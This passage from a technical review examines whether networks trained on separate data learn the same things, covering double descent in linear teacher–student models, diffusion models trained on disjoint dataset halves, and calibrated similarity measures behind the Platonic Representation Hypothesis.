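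Each student has two layers but is linear, so its output is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in the input. It can fit any $d$ examples exactly, but generally no more. The interpolation threshold, the point at which a network can just fit all its training data, is therefore at $n=d$.

With many more examples than weights, a student cannot fit all the noise, and much of it averages out. At the threshold, the student can fit every example in only one way. The inputs hardly vary in some directions, and fitting the noise there takes very large weights, which cause large errors on new inputs. With fewer examples than weights, many exact fits exist, and training from small starting weights leads to one with moderate weights. Test error therefore peaks at the threshold and is lower on both sides, a pattern called double descent.

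Let $\alpha=n/d$ be the number of training examples per weight. Umar and Laio derived the correlation between what the two students learn:

$$\rho^*=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}, & \alpha>1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha\cdot\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}, & \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

The students have the teacher's signal in common, but each has its own noise. In the first case, the correlation is the fraction of the variance in a student's weights that comes from the signal. The term $1/(\alpha-1)$ measures how much fitting the examples amplifies the noise, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches the threshold at 1.

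With an SNR of 5 and 1.1 examples per weight ($\alpha=1.1$), the fraction is 10 and the correlation is 5/15, or 0.33. The correlation rises to 5/6, or 0.83, with two examples per weight, and to 5/5.1, or 0.98, with eleven. With half an example per weight, the second case applies and gives a correlation of 2.5/7, or 0.36.

Comparing networks works well here when there are many examples. The two students have only the teacher in common, so whatever they share comes from the signal. But the extra $\alpha$ in the second case shows that differences between them are not always noise. With fewer examples than weights, a student learns about the teacher only in the directions that its own examples cover. Even without noise, two students with half an example per weight would have a correlation of only 0.5, because each would have correct information that the other lacked.

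The derivation assumes that the inputs in the two datasets vary along the same directions and that the first layer of each student has a simple structure. Umar and Laio compared the result with simulations of networks with 200 inputs, which supported it. They measured alignment by how well an input's closest neighbours in one network predict its neighbours in the other. For the linear students, this score depends only on the correlation:

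$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^{*2})-\tfrac12\rho^{*2}.$$

The score is about 1.14 when the correlation is 0.98 and 0.25 when it is 0.83, but below 0.01 when it is 0.33 or 0.36, so it barely distinguishes between weakly aligned networks.

### Nonlinear networks and real photographs

Umar and Laio then added a ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, to the students' hidden layer. They again trained pairs on separate datasets from the same teacher and averaged the results of 50 experiments. Alignment was lowest and test error peaked near the point where the number of examples equalled the number of weights. Unlike in the linear case, alignment did not fall to zero there. A higher SNR improved alignment on both sides of this point.

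For a more realistic test, Umar and Laio trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with between 100 and 25,000 pictures each. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture and starting weights. To lower the SNR, they replaced more of the training labels with random ones. They compared the two networks at the layer just before the output.

Alignment was again lowest near the interpolation threshold, and networks trained with fewer random labels were more alike. Random labels also raised the peak in test error, so label noise tended to reduce both alignment and accuracy in this experiment. The evidence that the two don't always change together comes mainly from the teacher–student experiments.

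### Whether better-aligned networks can generalize worse

Umar and Laio claim that one group of networks can be better aligned than another and still generalize worse. With more examples than weights, they found that a higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) improved alignment but left test error unchanged. With very few examples, it improved alignment but increased test error.

To check this, it helps to write out the test error. For large networks, the paper's general expression simplifies to

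$$E=\begin{cases}\sigma_\epsilon^2\,\dfrac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}, & \alpha>1,\\[2ex]\sigma_w^2(1-\alpha)+\dfrac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{1-\alpha}, & \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

This is the average squared difference between a student's output and the noisy answer for a new input. In the first case, it does not depend on $\sigma_w^2$. Umar and Laio found the same error there at every SNR, which is what we would expect if they raised the SNR by strengthening the teacher's signal while keeping the noise fixed.

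A stronger signal also makes the target, the number the student has to predict, vary more, so the error can rise even when the student generalizes better. With half an example per weight and a noise variance of 1, raising the SNR from 1 to 5 increases the correlation from 0.17 to 0.36 and the error from 2.5 to 4.5. The variance of the target rises from 2 to 6, so the error as a share of that variance falls from 1.25 to 0.75. A student that always answered zero would score 1 on this scale, so the students at an SNR of 5 do better than that baseline and those at an SNR of 1 do worse.

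This holds for any number of examples. A higher SNR always reduces the error once it is divided by the variance of the target. Raising the SNR by reducing the noise would also have reduced the raw error, from 2.5 to 0.9 in the same example with a signal variance of 1. The comparison between SNRs therefore reflects only the larger variance of the target. The ReLU networks learned from the same kind of teacher, so the same objection probably applies to their results.

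A different comparison supports part of the claim. In the table, the SNR stays at 5 and only the number of examples changes, so the target's variance is constant.

| Training examples per weight | Correlation between students | Test error as a share of the target's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Students with 1.2 examples per weight are more alike than students with 0.5, yet they predict no better than always answering zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), which analyses this kind of linear fitting, implies the same break-even point. The overall size of the weights affects test error but not correlation. Near the threshold, the students share more of the signal but also have much larger weights, so the noise they have fitted adds more to their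 test error.

The mismatch also occurs below the threshold. According to the same analysis, error reaches a local minimum at $\alpha=1-1/\sqrt{\text{SNR}}$, or about 0.55 for an SNR of 5. The correlation formula peaks later, at about 0.71. Between these points, extra examples raise the correlation from 0.38 to 0.42, while the error rises from 0.75 to 0.82 times the target's variance. This effect is small. Well above the threshold, more examples improve both alignment and accuracy. Agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions on a fixed task, but in the linear model this depends on how close the networks are to the threshold.

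Umar and Laio also compared a linear network with a ReLU network trained on the same data, which avoids the problem of different targets. The linear network had lower test error at almost every sample size, but the ReLU network's hidden layer was more informative about the linear network's hidden layer than the reverse. This may be partly because the linear network's hidden layer reduces to a single direction, while the ReLU network had 20 units. A less accurate network can therefore hold more information, but this result doesn't show that two inaccurate networks will agree.

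### When both networks learn the same errors

The noise in these pairs was independent, so neither network could learn the other's errors. An earlier experiment by Umar and colleagues shows what can happen when networks share their errors. Using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks at each of many widths on the same images with the same labels, including the wrong ones, but with different starting weights. They compared every pair on 2,000 test images.

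The hidden layers were least alike near the interpolation threshold, as in the later study. In very wide networks, however, they became almost equivalent at every level of label noise, even though the noise still raised test error. A close match between hidden layers would therefore not have revealed the errors caused by wrong training labels.

Networks might match in this way without having learned much. Umar and colleagues suggest that very wide hidden layers become similar to layers with fixed random weights. In their experiments on digits, layers trained on correct labels and layers with random weights predicted each other's neighbours better as the networks and datasets grew. The comparison therefore needs untrained networks of the same width as a baseline.

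When the labels were correct, the final scores for each class also became nearly equivalent in wide networks. When some labels were wrong, the scores on test images still differed, and the difference grew with the share of wrong labels. Umar and colleagues suggest using this difference to estimate how noisy a dataset is without the correct labels.

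## Image generators trained on separate halves of one dataset

The two linear networks trained on separate noisy data could not learn each other's errors. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison with diffusion models, which generate images. The results are some of the best evidence for the proposed test, but they also show that networks can make the same mistakes even when they share no training images.

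### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The core of a diffusion model is a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures. Developers add random noise to photographs and train the network to reduce the average squared difference between its output and the original. Many originals could have produced the same noisy picture, so the best possible output is the average of those originals, weighted by their probability.

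To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and moves it a small step towards the denoiser's output, usually adding a little fresh noise. It repeats this many times. Broad features such as the outline of a head appear first, and details follow.

The direction of each step comes from the score function, which gives the change that would most quickly make a noisy picture more probable. For a noisy picture $y$, an original $x$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

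$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $p_\sigma(y)$ is the probability density of the noisy picture, and $\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$ is the weighted average that an ideal denoiser returns. A trained denoiser therefore estimates the score function. If two networks have the same score function at every noise level, they generate the same pictures with the same probabilities.

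Suppose each picture is a single pixel and the training set has two pictures, with brightness 2 and 8. If the noisy brightness is 6 and $\sigma$ is 2, there is about an 82% probability that the original was 8. The probability-weighted average of the two originals is 6.9 and the score is (6.9 − 6)/4, or about 0.23, so the next step makes the pixel brighter. If $\sigma$ is only 0.5, the original was almost certainly 8, and the best output is 8.

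A denoiser that fitted its training set perfectly would converge on one of its training pictures as the noise decreased. It would produce only copies unless the training set were enormous, as Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. Diffusion models can make new pictures because their networks do not fit the training data perfectly.

### From copies to the same new face

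Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, tested whether two networks learn the same score function from different photographs. They trained two networks with the same architecture, each with 7.6 million weights, on non-overlapping sets of faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They did this with sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 photographs, and had both networks in each pair generate pictures from the same noise.

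With up to 100 photographs, each network produced near-copies of pictures from its own set, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it did not resemble the photographs in either set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared pictures using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two pictures that are identical except for overall contrast and near 0 for unrelated ones. As the training sets grew, the similarity between the two networks' pictures rose, while the similarity between each picture and its closest training photograph fell. The second measurement matters because the networks could also produce matching pictures by copying near-identical photographs that appeared in both sets. To prevent this, the researchers had removed photographs with a similarity above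 0.95 to another. They found the same transition with photographs of bedrooms and with a second architecture.

Training on separate halves gives the cleanest form of the test because each network can copy only its own photographs. Memorization therefore makes the networks differ, unlike in the random-label experiments, where networks memorized the same labels. If both networks produce the same new face, it can't be a photograph that both memorized. This comparison is harder to set up with language models because their training data often overlaps.

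The networks were not fully independent, even though they trained on separate photographs. Both sets came from one collection, and the same person could appear in both, in different photographs. The networks also shared an architecture and a training method.

The networks trained on 100,000 photographs sometimes produced two different faces from the same starting noise. In those cases, the images diverged about halfway through the generation process.

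### How much depends on sharing the noise

The networks shared the same starting noise, and the program also added the same fresh noise at each step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the original networks to test how much this added noise mattered. The pictures had an average similarity of 0.91 when the added noise was the same and 0.02 when it differed. The starting noise had little effect. With the same added noise, similarity was 0.93 when the starting noise was the same and 0.89 when it differed.

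Shared noise does not explain the whole result. The networks trained on 100 or fewer photographs also shared the same noise but produced different pictures. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also got matching bedroom images from a pair of networks using a method that adds no noise after the start.

The finding matters more for interpreting a mismatch, because even a single network will produce two different faces if it runs twice with different added noise. An auditor who gave two networks the same starting noise but different added noise could therefore wrongly conclude that they had learned different things, even if their score functions were the same.

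### Low variance and shared bias

Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a denoiser can perform worse than the best possible one. Variance is error that changes with the training sample, while bias is error that remains whichever sample the network is trained on, because the architecture and training method favour certain solutions.

Let $f_S(y)$ be the output of a network trained on set $S$, $\bar f(y)$ the average output over many possible training sets, and $f^*(y)$ the best possible output. In the standard decomposition, the average squared error is

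$$\mathbb{E}_S\lVert f_S-f^*\rVert^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\lVert f_S-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\lVert\bar f-f^*\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

For two networks trained on independent sets $S$ and $S'$, the average squared difference between their outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f_S-f_{S'}\rVert^2=2\times\text{variance}.$$

The bias does not appear in the second formula. Suppose the best output for a pixel is 10, and networks return 7.9 or 8.1 equally often. The variance is 0.01 and the squared bias is 4. Two networks differ by 0.2 half of the time and otherwise agree, so their average squared difference is only 0.02, even though both are wrong by about 2.

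Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as variance near zero, regardless of bias. The usual definition also requires the results to be correct. They regard the quality of the generated faces as a sign of low bias but not proof, because nobody knows the best possible denoiser for photographs.

### Image classes that expose the bias

To measure bias, Kadkhodaie and colleagues made images for which they knew what the best denoiser would do. One set contained 100,000 pictures of a disk on a plain background. The pictures differed only in the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps the part of a noisy picture that corresponds to small changes in these five properties and removes everything else.

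The trained network kept those five kinds of change, but it also kept leftover noise as wavy patterns along the edge of the disk and across the background. It kept more of these patterns as the noise level fell, so it moved further from the best solution. Similar patterns appeared in a network trained on sine waves, where only two kinds of change were needed.

Another test used faces with their pixels shuffled in the same way in every picture. A denoiser could unshuffle the pixels, clean up the face and shuffle it again, so the best possible error is the same as for ordinary faces. The network trained on shuffled faces still did much worse, probably because its architecture relies on neighbouring pixels being related.

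These tests compared individual networks with the best solution, not with each other. However, the same unnecessary patterns appeared with different image classes and two architectures, so a second network trained on different disks would probably have them too. The networks performed nearly as well as possible when the wavy patterns suited the images, as with smooth regions separated by smooth edges.

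Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, found that models trained with different objectives made the same mistake. They trained three kinds of model on points arranged in a spiral, where they could calculate the true score function. Even with 100,000 training points, all three moved noisy points straight towards the centre instead of following the curve. Agreement among these models was therefore not evidence that their solution was correct.

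### What two matching generators may have missed

Two networks may also match because they have learned the same simple statistics. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained networks of two architectures on separate sets of 30,000 faces. The networks generated matching pictures across both the sets and the architectures. The researchers then predicted these pictures using only the average face in each set and how pixels vary together. The predictions for the two sets were almost identical and resembled the networks' pictures.

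Wang and colleagues also split photographs into two sets that differed in these statistics. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less. Much of the original agreement therefore seems to depend on basic statistics that any two large random samples of faces would share.

With only 3,000 photographs in each set, the networks no longer copied their training data, but the faces they generated were too smooth and too close to the average face. Limited data had given both networks this same bias, which was gone by about 30,000 photographs.

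Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, show that two generators can match without having learned the main factor that organizes the data. They analysed linear generators trained on data in which one direction has a variance of $1+\beta$ and every other direction has a variance of 1. With $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, the generators begin to detect the special direction only when

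$$\frac{n}{d}>\frac{1}{\beta^2}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, this takes more than four examples per dimension. Just below four, their formula already gives a similarity above 0.9 between the two generators' outputs. A single direction contributes little to the overall similarity when there are thousands of others.

The same separation appeared in real diffusion models. Maillard and Goldt removed the effect of the large-scale brightness patterns that dominate photographs, then looked for the main remaining factor in generated faces, including those from Kadkhodaie and colleagues. Networks abruptly began to agree on this factor as the training sets grew, but the similarity of whole pictures did not show when this happened.

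Maillard and Goldt also point out that two generators can learn the same subset of the data and miss the rest. For example, they might produce matching faces but never draw anyone wearing glasses. The match on new pictures in the original experiment is good evidence that the generators' output does not depend on particular training photographs, but not that they have learned everything important about faces.

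### Agreement fades as networks memorize

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that whether an image generator copies or generalizes depends on the length of training as well as the number of training photographs. They trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and compared the pictures the networks generated throughout training, using the same starting noise and added noise for both.

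At first, the two networks produced nearly identical pictures. After a certain point, their pictures grew steadily less alike and closer to each network's own training set. The same pair would therefore pass the agreement test early in training and fail it later. In other experiments with pictures and text, Favero and colleagues found that the training time before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training examples.

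Bonnaire and colleagues found the same relationship in a network with 4 million weights trained on photographs of faces. Picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of training set size. Copying began after about 300 steps per photograph, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. They expect no copying, however long training lasts, if the number of photographs is above a threshold that depends on the model.

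Emmerling and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of only 500 butterfly pictures, and the networks still produced similar images. Training lasted only 50 passes through the data, so it may have stopped before copying began.

Architecture also changes the threshold. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) compared variants of one architecture trained on the same 1,000 faces. Some produced new faces, but a variant in which each output pixel depended on too large an area of the picture produced exact copies. An auditor therefore can't rule out memorization from the size of the training set alone.

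Comparing networks can reveal memorization that ordinary testing misses. Developers often stop training when the error on new pictures reaches its minimum. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same network on two separate datasets and found that the generated pictures could become unusually close to the training data while this error was still falling. Stopping at the minimum may therefore be too late to protect private training pictures.

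### Disagreement over fine detail

The original comparison started from pure noise, so it mainly tested whether the networks form the same overall picture. Pavlova and Wei instead took two networks, each trained on a separate set of 100,000 faces, and compared how they removed varying amounts of noise added to clean photographs.

At high noise ($\sigma=1$), the networks changed the picture in almost the same direction, whereas at the lowest noise level ($\sigma=0.001$), the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.55. Their outputs looked alike at every noise level, but at low noise they moved further apart with each step. Networks trained on 1,000 or fewer photographs disagreed much more, with similarities near zero at low noise.

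Disagreement here does not necessarily mean that the larger networks had memorized details. A network trained on 100,000 faces removed noise about equally well from training photographs and new ones. At very low noise, it made both kinds of photograph slightly worse. With almost no noise left to remove, much of each network's correction was probably its own error. Some differences between networks are just imprecise estimates, so a difference isn't necessarily evidence of memorization or a learned peculiarity.

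According to Wang and colleagues' theory, this happens because fine details vary less than broad features, so networks need more photographs to estimate the details reliably. The low-noise results therefore limit the original conclusion to the broader structure of the pictures, since two networks can agree on a face without having learned the same fine texture.

### A theory of when copying begins

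*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) offers an explanation of when memorization gives way to generalization. Its model computes each pixel from only part of the noisy picture, such as a small patch around that pixel. It calculates how likely each training picture is to have produced that part, then averages the pixel's values across the training pictures, weighted by those probabilities. The model therefore copies the pixel from a training picture when only one is plausible, and blends values from several when many are.

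Let $N$ be the number of training pictures and $I$ the mutual information between the patch and the original picture, which measures how much the patch narrows down the possible originals. For large datasets, the remaining uncertainty is

$$S=\max(0,\ \ln N-I).$$

Roughly $e^S$ training pictures remain plausible. Suppose a patch provides 8 units of information. With 100,000 training pictures, $\ln N$ is about 11.5, so $S$ is 11.5 − 8 = 3.5 and about 33 pictures remain plausible. With 1,000 pictures, $\ln N$ is 6.9, which is less than 8, so the patch is enough to identify a single picture. The patch stops being enough when the training set exceeds $e^8$, or about 3,000 pictures.

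Larger patches and lower noise both provide more information, so a model must use smaller patches as the noise falls to avoid copying. Hunt and colleagues compared this patch-based model with networks of two architectures trained on separate halves of four image datasets. Early in training, networks trained on different halves produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. The patch-based model's predictions typically accounted for 85% to 93% of the variation in these pictures, although the fit slowly worsened after about 10 to 30 passes through the data. The theory leaves out other effects of architecture and training, so it does not give an exact threshold for every trained network.

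Reliance on small patches explains how separate networks can agree without sharing any photographs. If both networks rely on small patches, neither can identify a particular training picture, and both blend patterns common across their datasets. But small patches can exclude information that a good denoiser needs. In one test, patches 7 pixels wide gave the best results. With patches 15 pixels wide, the model reproduced a training picture perfectly but denoised a new one poorly. With patches 5 pixels wide, it did not memorize, but it denoised both pictures poorly.

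## Large pretrained models: how much of the measured similarity was learned

The image generators in the previous section learned from separate halves of one collection. Large pretrained models, which developers train on broad data before adapting them to particular tasks, allow a more demanding comparison because they can differ in data, architecture and even type of input. If an image model and a language model still arrange their representations of the same things in similar ways, the most obvious explanation is that pictures and texts describe the same world.

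Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This is the strongest case for treating what networks share as general knowledge.

### The evidence for a shared model of the world

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs, measuring how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between models. Models that solved more of 19 classification tasks had more similar representations. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks, each trained on a different dataset, and some of those datasets were synthetic. The weaker models' representations may have differed partly because the models were trained on different images.

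The comparison between image models and language models avoids this problem. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave each picture to an image model and its caption to a language model, and checked whether the picture's nearest neighbours in the image model matched the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. Some of the image models had trained without any text, so copied training examples are unlikely to explain the match.

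Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect it. For two events $a$ and $b$, let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that they occur close together. Their pointwise mutual information is

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}.$$

Suppose smoke and fire each appear in 10% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes, and their pointwise mutual information would be 0. If they appear together in 5%, it is ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. Huh and colleagues show that an idealized network that learns to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs ends up with similarities equal to these values, apart from a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, any two pictures would occur together as often as their descriptions, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions would learn the same similarities.

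Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and many sentences describe nothing visible. The highest overlap Huh and colleagues found was 0.16, so fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. They leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

### Why unrelated networks can score above zero

A score of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated models would get. With CKA, unrelated models can score surprisingly high. In the first section's example, networks A and B, with one neuron each, had a CKA of 0.75 on three inputs. We can break any real connection between them by pairing A's three activations with B's in a random order. Of the six possible orders, four give a score of 0.75 and two give 0, so the average is 0.5. The original score of 0.75 is therefore no evidence that the networks have anything in common.

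*From Plato to Aristotle* gives the average for layers of any size. Let $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ be the variances of a layer's activations along its principal components. The layer's effective dimension is

$$D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which is 500 if the activations vary equally along 500 directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. With $n$ inputs in random order, the average CKA of layers A and B is

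$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}.$$

In the example, both effective dimensions are 1 and $n$ is 3, which gives 0.5 again. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 50 would average about 0.05, and two layers with an effective dimension of 500 would average about 0.49. Wider layers can have a higher effective dimension, so they can look more alike simply because they are wide. Using more inputs reduces this effect.

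Neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable because its average under random pairing is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. With ten neighbours ($k$) and 1,024 inputs ($n$), that average is about 0.01. The overlap between language and image models is well above this, at 0.16.

The choice of layers can also inflate measured similarity. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually exceed their average. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) filled the layers of artificial models with random numbers and found that the highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Large models tend to be wider and deeper,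 so width and depth could each produce a false trend towards convergence.

### Measuring the inflation by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure the inflation directly. For a language model and an image model, their procedure is as follows:

1. Compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, using the correct captions, and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. Use the same shuffled order for every layer, and again record the highest score.
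3. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 199 times.
4. Sort all 200 scores, including the original, and take the 190th as the threshold $\tau$. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
5. Rescale the original score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 with a threshold of 0.50 and 0.56 with a threshold of 0.10. For a single pair of layers chosen in advance, the procedure is the same but skips the search for the highest score.

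Shuffling removes only coincidental similarity. The similarity score of two untrained networks may still exceed the threshold, because nearly identical sentences produce similar activations in each network. Researchers also need to compare untrained networks to find out how much of a score comes from learning.

### Whether similarity still grows with capability

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and image models with 204 pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

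This weakens the original hypothesis less than it might seem to, because Huh and colleagues had seen only a very weak trend with CKA and based their main results on neighbour overlap.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, question whether results about random numbers explain why wide models score higher. They propose that a representation is a sum of directions for an input's attributes, such as "animal" or "red". A wider layer can keep these directions closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less and the attributes that two models share show up more clearly. Across 30 models, they found that attribute directions overlapped less in wider layers. Wider models may therefore score higher partly because their representations really are more similar. This objection applies more to the random-number explanation than to the shuffling,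 which uses the models' actual activations and does not assume that they resemble random numbers.

In October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle* objected more directly that calibrating the highest score can itself remove the trend. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest effective dimension, which need not be the layers that match best. Suppose the best-matching layers of a small language model and an image model have a CKA of 0.40, and the threshold is 0.20. The calibrated score is 0.25. In a larger language model, the best match rises to 0.50, but another layer has a much higher effective dimension, which raises the threshold to 0.40. The calibrated score falls to 0.17, although the best-matching layers have become more alike.

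The paper tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with an image model.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead compared layers at a fixed position, either the middle or the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family.

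The objection shows only that the trend could be real. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results rest on three model sizes each, too few to rule out chance. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score also reversed the trend, which the researchers had not predicted.

The trend can also depend on how researchers handle a few extreme activations, even for neighbour overlap, where it survived calibration. Huh and colleagues capped extreme values before comparing models. With capping, the correlations with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The evidence that language and image models share some structure is much stronger than the evidence that they share more as they grow.

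### Agreement on neighbours but not on distances

CKA differs from neighbour overlap in that it uses all the inputs, not just close ones, and depends on the distances between them. In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separated these two differences using a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Checking which links appear in both models' trees covers the whole collection but ignores the links' lengths.

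After calibration, the overlap between trees grew with model capability, much as neighbour overlap did. The researchers then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the models. At one setting, a difference of 10% reduced a link's weight to about 0.39. The average score fell to about 35% of its original value for trees and 39% for neighbours, and the trend with capability weakened for both. This suggests that the models agree more on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are.

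The tree result is weaker evidence of agreement across the whole collection than it appears. As *From Plato to Aristotle* points out, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that the models' trees shared, so the measure largely repeats neighbour overlap. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but the paper did not establish that they increased with model size.

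Neighbour overlap also has a weakness, in that it depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the image model and a car whose caption names the same make for the language model. The paper concludes that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently, and that the trend with language ability levels off for recent models.

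*From Plato to Aristotle* gives a mechanical explanation for part of the drop. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the input, so the score tests finer distinctions. But as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images with captions, the overlap between copies of the language model Pythia-410M with different seeds hardly changed, while the overlap between language and image models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

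The car example also shows a problem with treating unshared content as memorized or peculiar. The image model's knowledge of poses and the language model's knowledge of makes could both apply correctly to new cars, even though the models don't share this knowledge.

Rare content causes a similar problem. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. The pattern fitted an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times rarer would have twice the error. Models may therefore differ on a rare word because each has estimated its meaning imprecisely, rather than because one has memorized something about it.

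### Untrained models that look more alike than trained ones

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while the same models with random starting weights averaged 0.864. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435, so layer width is unlikely to be the main reason the untrained models scored higher.

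Untrained models have no knowledge of the world, so their CKA of 0.864 cannot be a sign of such knowledge. Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. The first conclusion fits the numbers, but the second does not follow from them. Untrained models might group problems by length or wording, while trained models group them by subject. Both sets of models would then have high scores for different reasons, and subtracting one score from the other would not show how much of the trained models' similarity was learned.

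Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one.

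This is weak evidence that shared information goes unused. The classifier did only about three percentage points better than the simple guess, so there may have been little shared information to remove. Also, its task was to predict whether an answer would be correct, which may depend on how hard the question looks, and a model does not need that information to produce the answer.

Surprisingly, the models were more similar on problems that most of them failed. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Having fewer inputs raises CKA slightly, but neighbour overlap showed the same difference. A test of four models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) makes the number of inputs an even less likely explanation. The problems that all four solved were the smaller group, which should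 have raised their CKA, but it was 0.827, compared with 0.962 for problems that none solved.

The result does not hold for every subject. The difference was clear in science and truthfulness and negligible in common sense. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods work in arithmetic, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas other subjects allow several routes to a correct answer. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it. Models can have very similar representations of problems that most of them get wrong, so a high similarity score does not show that their shared content is correct.

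Usama and Chang report that similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the question. CKA was 0.875 before the layer at which a classifier could first predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 after it. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274.

### When similarity arises during training

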